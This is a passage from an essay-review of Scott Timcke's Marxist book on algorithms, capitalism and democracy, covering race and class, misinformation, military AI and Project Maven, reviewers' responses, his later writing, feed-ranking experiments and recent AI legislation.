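In Chapter 5, Timcke criticises communication scholars for neglecting race and its connection with class. Following the political scientist Adolph Reed, he sees race and class as overlapping parts of one system of power rooted in capitalist labour relations, and he doesn't want to reduce race to a side effect of economics. Scholars who discuss race alone miss who profits from racial divisions, while those who discuss class alone tend to picture workers as white.

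Timcke takes his main historical example, in Chapter 6, from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. In 1860 some five million white Southerners owned no slaves, and about 8,000 slaveholders dominated ownership. After the Civil War, planters feared that poor whites and freed black workers would organise together. The planters stoked racial resentment and offered poor whites a higher status than black people, which partly made up for low wages. But white workers lost the bargaining power that a united workforce would have had.

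It is less clear whether capitalism needs racism. The historian Ellen Meiksins Wood argued that capitalism is conceivable without racial divisions but not without class. Timcke, paraphrasing Reed, says capitalism doesn't strictly need racism any more than it needs railways or computers, though it came to depend on all of them. But a page later he calls a capitalist society "absolutely and necessarily committed to sexism and racism". The history supports the weaker claim, because it shows that employers used racism, not that they needed it.

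Timcke thinks modern misinformation also helps the wealthy keep power. He argues that both main parties protect capital, so neither can offer lasting relief from the hardship it causes. Instead, they compete over divisive issues and blame outsiders for problems. During the Red Scares, for example, conservatives presented socialism as a foreign threat, which discouraged workers from criticising their employers. He concludes that misinformation "stems from an active avoidance of the social question" and that better fact-checking will not fix it.

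Timcke applies this to Russian interference in the 2016 election. He accepts that Russia stole Democratic Party documents and used fake social media accounts, but he says Democrats exaggerated the importance of the interference because blaming a foreign culprit spared them from examining their own record on inequality. Russian agents spent only about $100,000 on Facebook advertising, by the company's count, and researchers found little measurable effect. Trump told his supporters that the affair was an elite plot against him, an explanation that, like the Democrats', left out capitalism.

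Small advertising budgets, however, aren't a measure of how much the stolen documents mattered, and Timcke himself calls the hacking the most notable of Russia's measures. He also applies a double standard when he treats Cambridge Analytica's attempt to sway the election as significant whether or not it worked, but plays down Russia's because it had no measurable effect. And he is wrong that Facebook would lose its immunity from lawsuits over users' posts if it policed falsehoods. Congress wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act partly so that companies could remove material without losing that protection.

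Timcke also defines misinformation very broadly. He includes planters' propaganda, the Red Scares and much of ordinary party politics, and says misinformation has conditioned Americans for centuries. This is a useful reminder that political lying is older than social media. But such a broad definition makes it hard to say what Facebook changed, which a reader might expect to learn from a book about algorithms.

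### Artificial intelligence and the security state

Chapter 7 begins with a popular view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest between nations. The analyst Nicholas Wright predicted that a struggle between liberal democracy and "digital authoritarianism" would define the century, because AI might let governments make their citizens rich while still controlling them. Another writer, Jeremy Straub, called AI the weapon of the next Cold War.

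Timcke objects to this idea of a race, first because buying more technology does not automatically produce more power. Armies have to reorganise before they can use it well. He cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. Timcke also thinks that talk of a race between states hides the companies and investors who compete and cooperate across borders. He advises readers to ask whose agenda it serves when leaders insist that foreigners threaten the country.

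The second objection is incomplete, because governments can be rivals even while their companies trade. Timcke himself explains Russia's annexation of Crimea by relying on John Mearsheimer, a scholar of great-power rivalry, who argues that NATO's expansion gave Moscow reason to fear for its security. If that explanation works for Russia, Timcke can't rule out a similar one for the American and Chinese pursuit of AI.

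Timcke's best case study is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, to identify targets in drone footage. Google won a contract for it in 2017. A manager there urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI "at ALL COSTS", for fear of the press. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against building technology for war, and in 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract. The episode supports Timcke against Lind, since many well-paid engineers who would belong to Lind's managerial elite opposed the company's management. One organiser said the dispute helped people see they were "still workers, not owners". But their leverage was limited, because Microsoft and Amazon continued to work for the military.

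Timcke has less evidence for his claim that the United States tests AI weapons on poor people abroad, out of public view. For Syria, he quotes an American general who said that his forces analysed social media to help find targets. For Niger, he describes a $110 million drone base at Agadez and the arming of American drones in 2018, and says it is "likely" that the drones used similar AI weapons. But the United States had flown armed drones since 2001, so their presence in Niger doesn't show that anyone was testing AI there. In the conclusion he adds that rulers are testing new technologies of authoritarianism in case they need them at home, but he names no system that was tested abroad and then used at home.

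Timcke identifies a real danger in the speed of military targeting software. If software selects targets faster than people can follow, and even its makers don't fully understand how, officers may not notice its mistakes. He takes the military's willingness to use it anyway as a sign of how little capital values human life, but a general afraid of losing a war might take the same risk under any economic system.

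P. W. Singer and Emerson Brooking, who write about war and social media, argued that "a new kind of communication became a new kind of war". Timcke changes this to "a new kind of communication preserves an old kind of polity". He means that the new techniques serve the old purpose of protecting capital. This idea sums up much of the book, including the examples of the planters and the campaign donors, and helps explain why so many of his examples would make sense without computers.

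### The remedy

Timcke puts his hope in the revival of American socialism. The Democratic Socialists of America grew from 6,500 members in 2012 to more than 60,000 by the time he wrote, and he expects any real democratization to come from broad movements like this. He thinks higher wages or a more diverse ruling class would not be enough. He agrees with the writers Meagan Day and Micah Uetricht, who want workers to control their workplaces democratically, and he says in passing that the Senate and the Electoral College should be abolished.

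Timcke doesn't explain how workers would run a search engine or a social network, or who would decide what data it could collect. Most of the people a platform tracks are not its employees, so staff control would not by itself give users a say. He is also unclear about how the movement would win. He writes that elections, as now practised, serve only to exclude, co-opt or divide dissatisfied workers, but the socialist revival that encourages him grew largely out of two election campaigns.

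## How did reviewers receive the book, and how has its argument fared since?

Two scholars reviewed the book at length: Juan M. del Nido of the University of Cambridge for the London School of Economics in 2021, and Katrina Matheson of York University in *Science & Technology Studies* in 2022. Bristol University Press's page for the book also has an endorsement from Victor Pickard of the University of Pennsylvania, who calls it "provocative and illuminating". The publisher credits another line of praise to the New Books Network, but the same sentence appears in its own description of the book, so it is weak evidence of how readers responded.

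Both reviewers value the book's attention to class. Matheson thinks sociologists who study algorithms can't leave class out. Del Nido observes that many researchers study how to improve algorithms. He places Timcke in a smaller group, with the scholar Kate Crawford, who argue that living through data changes people's lives in ways nobody has fully accounted for. He finds Timcke's persistent Marxism original because few others had used Marxism to study depoliticization. He especially admires the part of Chapter 1 on consent and the ownership of data.

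The two reviewers' complaints are about the book's focus, evidence and tone. Neither mentions Timcke's mistakes about election results or his errors in reproducing Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

### Too little about algorithms

Del Nido calls the title misleading, because most of the book doesn't discuss algorithms and the index doesn't list the word. The chapters on wealthy donors and the Democratic primaries support his criticism. Timcke could answer that his definition of algorithms is broad enough to cover every chapter, but a definition that broad makes the word nearly meaningless.

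Matheson would have liked to read about the software that police use to predict crime, courts use in sentencing and welfare agencies use to screen applicants. She also mentions predatory marketing, which Timcke does cover in his scenario about high-interest loans. Chapter 1 has related material, where Timcke reports that the data company Palantir had a $53 million contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, and that Amazon pitched its services, including facial recognition, to state agencies. He also points out a flaw in Customs and Border Protection's assurance that it exempts US citizens from biometric tracking. Officers have to identify travellers before exempting them, so even citizens go through some screening.

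These examples take up about two pages. Timcke says it "does not really matter" how well any one product works, because tracking gives officials a justification for policies they already favour. That may be true of the officials, but it leaves out what happens to the people they track, and this is where Matheson finds fieldwork lacking.

She names Virginia Eubanks as a model, and Timcke cites Eubanks as an ally. For *Automating Inequality* (2018), Eubanks interviewed people in Indiana who had lost benefits after the state hired IBM and other contractors to automate its welfare system. Many couldn't find out what they had done wrong, which is a good example of what Timcke calls encoded subordination. But claimants and their advocates protested, and the governor cancelled IBM's contract in 2009. A case like this would have let Timcke show how officials can use software to shut down a dispute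 and how people can reopen it.

The book already contains Timcke's best replies to del Nido and Matheson. He says he won't survey the large literature on algorithms because he is interested "more in method than content". This partly answers del Nido, who accepts that no author has to survey a whole field and asks only for enough engagement to show where Timcke's claims stand. Chapter 2 would have benefited from that engagement, since a closer look at economics would have made clear that game theory isn't econometrics. Timcke also argues that researchers need concepts before they can make empirical statements. This would answer Matheson if Timcke had kept to concepts, but much of the book consists of particular claims about what donors, party officials and generals did, and those claims need ordinary evidence.

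### Vague words and a manifesto

Del Nido also complains that words such as "unfreedom" and "fascism" are too vague. He is only half right about "unfreedom", because Timcke does define it, though broadly. Timcke explains that capitalism subordinates people's lives to the extraction of surplus value, so that they are "not free to fully develop their capacities as they see fit". The complaint about "fascism" is fairer. Timcke calls the United States "the leading exporter of the machinery of Western fascism" without saying what the machinery is or which countries import it, and he scoffs at commentators who expect fascism to be coherent.

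Both reviewers say the book reads in places like a manifesto. Timcke seems to have expected this, because he insists in the introduction that Marxist analysis "is not editorializing about one's personal politics" and that he has little patience for dogmatism. In the same introduction, he calls Trump "the quintessential vulgar capitalist of our era". But del Nido goes too far when he suggests that Timcke frames the study as a way to "retake" the roughly 1,000 seats that Democrats lost under Obama. In that passage Timcke is criticising liberals and arguing that civic engagement alone won't win the seats back. His strong opinions are a problem only when they take the place of evidence, as when he dismisses rival explanations of Sanders's defeats.

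Matheson shares the book's hopes for organised labour. She points to the new union at an Amazon warehouse in New York, which won support even though the company spent more than $4 million campaigning against unionisation. She finds the conflict "distinctly twentieth century" and takes this as support for Timcke's view that new technology serves old purposes.

### What Timcke has changed his mind about

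Timcke doesn't appear to have replied to either reviewer. He has since written a good deal about AI and democracy, keeping some of the book's arguments and moving away from others.

Timcke (2023) divided society into the propertied and the propertyless. The propertied, usually a minority, fear that the majority will vote to take their wealth, so at best they concede some welfare to prevent a revolt. This is close to the model by Acemoglu and Robinson that he had attacked two years earlier, but without the equations. He also extended the idea of reification to AI. He argued that saying IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 credits a machine with the work of the people who built it.

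Timcke's work on Africa is more cautious than the book. In *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*, Timcke and Hlomani (2024) found "no definitive answers" about whether AI would strengthen or endanger democracy there. In the policy brief introduced by Research ICT Africa's *Focus on the democratic fundamentals*, he argues that countries need political and civic reform before AI can do much for their elections. This argument fits the book's suspicion of technical fixes.

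Timcke's argument changed most in 2025. He had written in 2021 that the ruling class has captured computing, but in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* (2025) he writes that it "need not", which treats capture as something people can still avoid. *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding* otherwise repeats the book's test almost word for word, that researchers should ask how AI changes or preserves the balance of power between labour and capital. Timcke also still thinks property matters more than misinformation.

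Timcke proposes that governments tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than investment in equipment and software, so that companies have less reason to replace people. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had already argued for a similar tax reform in *Power and Progress* (2023). Timcke also wants workers and citizens to have property rights over their data, to support a functioning data market. This is hard to reconcile with the book, which blamed the Strava affair on laws that treat data as private property, because data would still be for sale even if more people owned it.

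Timcke's interest in Rawls goes back to the book. It criticised Rawls's kind of liberalism, but also suggested that people who accept a theory of justice like his may have a duty to pursue some technologies, a suggestion Timcke repeated in 2025. Later that year, Benton (2025) announced in *ACEPS* that Timcke would give a talk on "the Demise of the Rawlsian Social Pact". He has, however, moved closer to the auditors whose remedies he once found inadequate. In *African media must follow the money and treat AI as a story*, Timcke (2025) supports mandatory impact assessments when governments use AI, and funding for independent oversight. He still tells journalists to ask who controls AI systems, and notes that African workers earn $1 to $3 an hour labelling images for these systems.

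Timcke criticized progressive neoliberals for adjusting distribution within capitalism and stopping there. By that standard, fairer payroll taxes and a market in personal data are progressive neoliberal policies. A Marxist can support reforms without giving up on larger changes, though, and someone who writes policy briefs needs to recommend things that governments might do.

Timcke returns to Marx in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, an essay on professional work. He argues that lawyers, engineers and analysts used to have leverage because companies could get their expertise only by hiring them. AI companies can now rent out something similar by the token, the small unit of text they use for billing. Even if the systems work only in part, he says, employers depend less on professionals. This is a sensible change of emphasis from 2023, when he was mainly worried about people exaggerating what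 AI could do.

Timcke also revises the book's argument in two ways in the essay. He says he makes no claim about the conscious intent of particular firms or investors, whereas in the book he argued that the ruling class had become conscious of itself. The newer version is easier to defend, because companies can move in the same direction without a shared plan. But the essay also weakens the book's grounds for hope. Timcke had argued that workers matter politically because owners depend on them for profit. If AI reduces that dependence, strikes become less of a threat, and he doesn't suggest another source of leverage in the essay. He may take this up in *AI and Democracy*, which EthicsLab's *Dr Scott Timcke* describes as in progress.

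### Do platforms shape political views?

In an essay about the themes of his book, Timcke (2024) wrote that algorithms help sort people into clusters that see their fellow citizens as enemies. Academics working with Meta had studied something close to this during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a feed that showed the newest posts first. The study included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Over three months, those with this feed spent much less time on the platforms, but neither their opinions nor their hostility towards the other party measurably changed.

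Later experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and moved them up or down. This changed how warmly people felt about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking on nearly 5,000 American users for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off had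 no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. That may help explain the 2020 result, since Meta's users had already used algorithmic feeds for years.

These findings support Timcke's concern about who controls a feed, because X can change the ranking for everyone at once. They give less support to his picture of citizens turned into enemies, because X's algorithm changed some opinions but had no measurable effect on hostility between the parties, and the effect Piccardi and colleagues found was small. The experiments also don't show that feeds protect capitalism. A shift towards Republican priorities may help one party beat the other, but on Timcke's account both parties serve capital.

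### Who owns the computers?

The evidence that a few companies control computing is much stronger than it was in 2021. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, The Next Web, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. In 2025 Timcke described two possible futures, one with many small AI providers using open models and another with a few dominant companies. Spending on this scale points to the second, at least for physical infrastructure.

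The spending figures don't show that the owners share an agenda. The five companies compete, and the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investment. Fear of falling behind could explain that without any class plan. A person also doesn't have to be a Marxist to worry about concentrated wealth. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* warns that AI could increase inequality and with it the influence of elites, and that a weakened democracy would then be less able to reduce inequality. The spending figures fit this argument as well as they fit Timcke's, and they can't show whether the remedy is redistribution or workers' control.

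### Has AI dropped out of political argument?

Several proposals for controlling AI count against one form of Timcke's claim, that people can no longer imagine an alternative. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. It mainly addresses danger, but other proposals address ownership. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. RadicalxChange's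 *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* proposes giving one stake to the people whose work trains the models and another to society as a whole.

The laws that states have passed fit his argument better. From January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. California already requires published frameworks and gives companies 15 days to report incidents, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Timcke would say that these states treat AI as a social problem, because the laws make companies disclose and report but leave ownership unchanged. The political scientist Hahrie Han and a co-author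 make a related complaint, according to *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. They suggest that many people in AI would prefer "a version of democracy that gets rid of the politics".

But modest laws don't prove that capital blocked bolder ones, because many voters may want safer AI without wanting the state to own it. Some of the rules also limit what owners can do with their property. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so they will no longer be able to choose whether outsiders check their work (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Casar also wants the next Congress to ban AI that builds better AI. That would be a harder test of how far elected politicians can go, because it would stop companies from developing something they expect to be very profitable.
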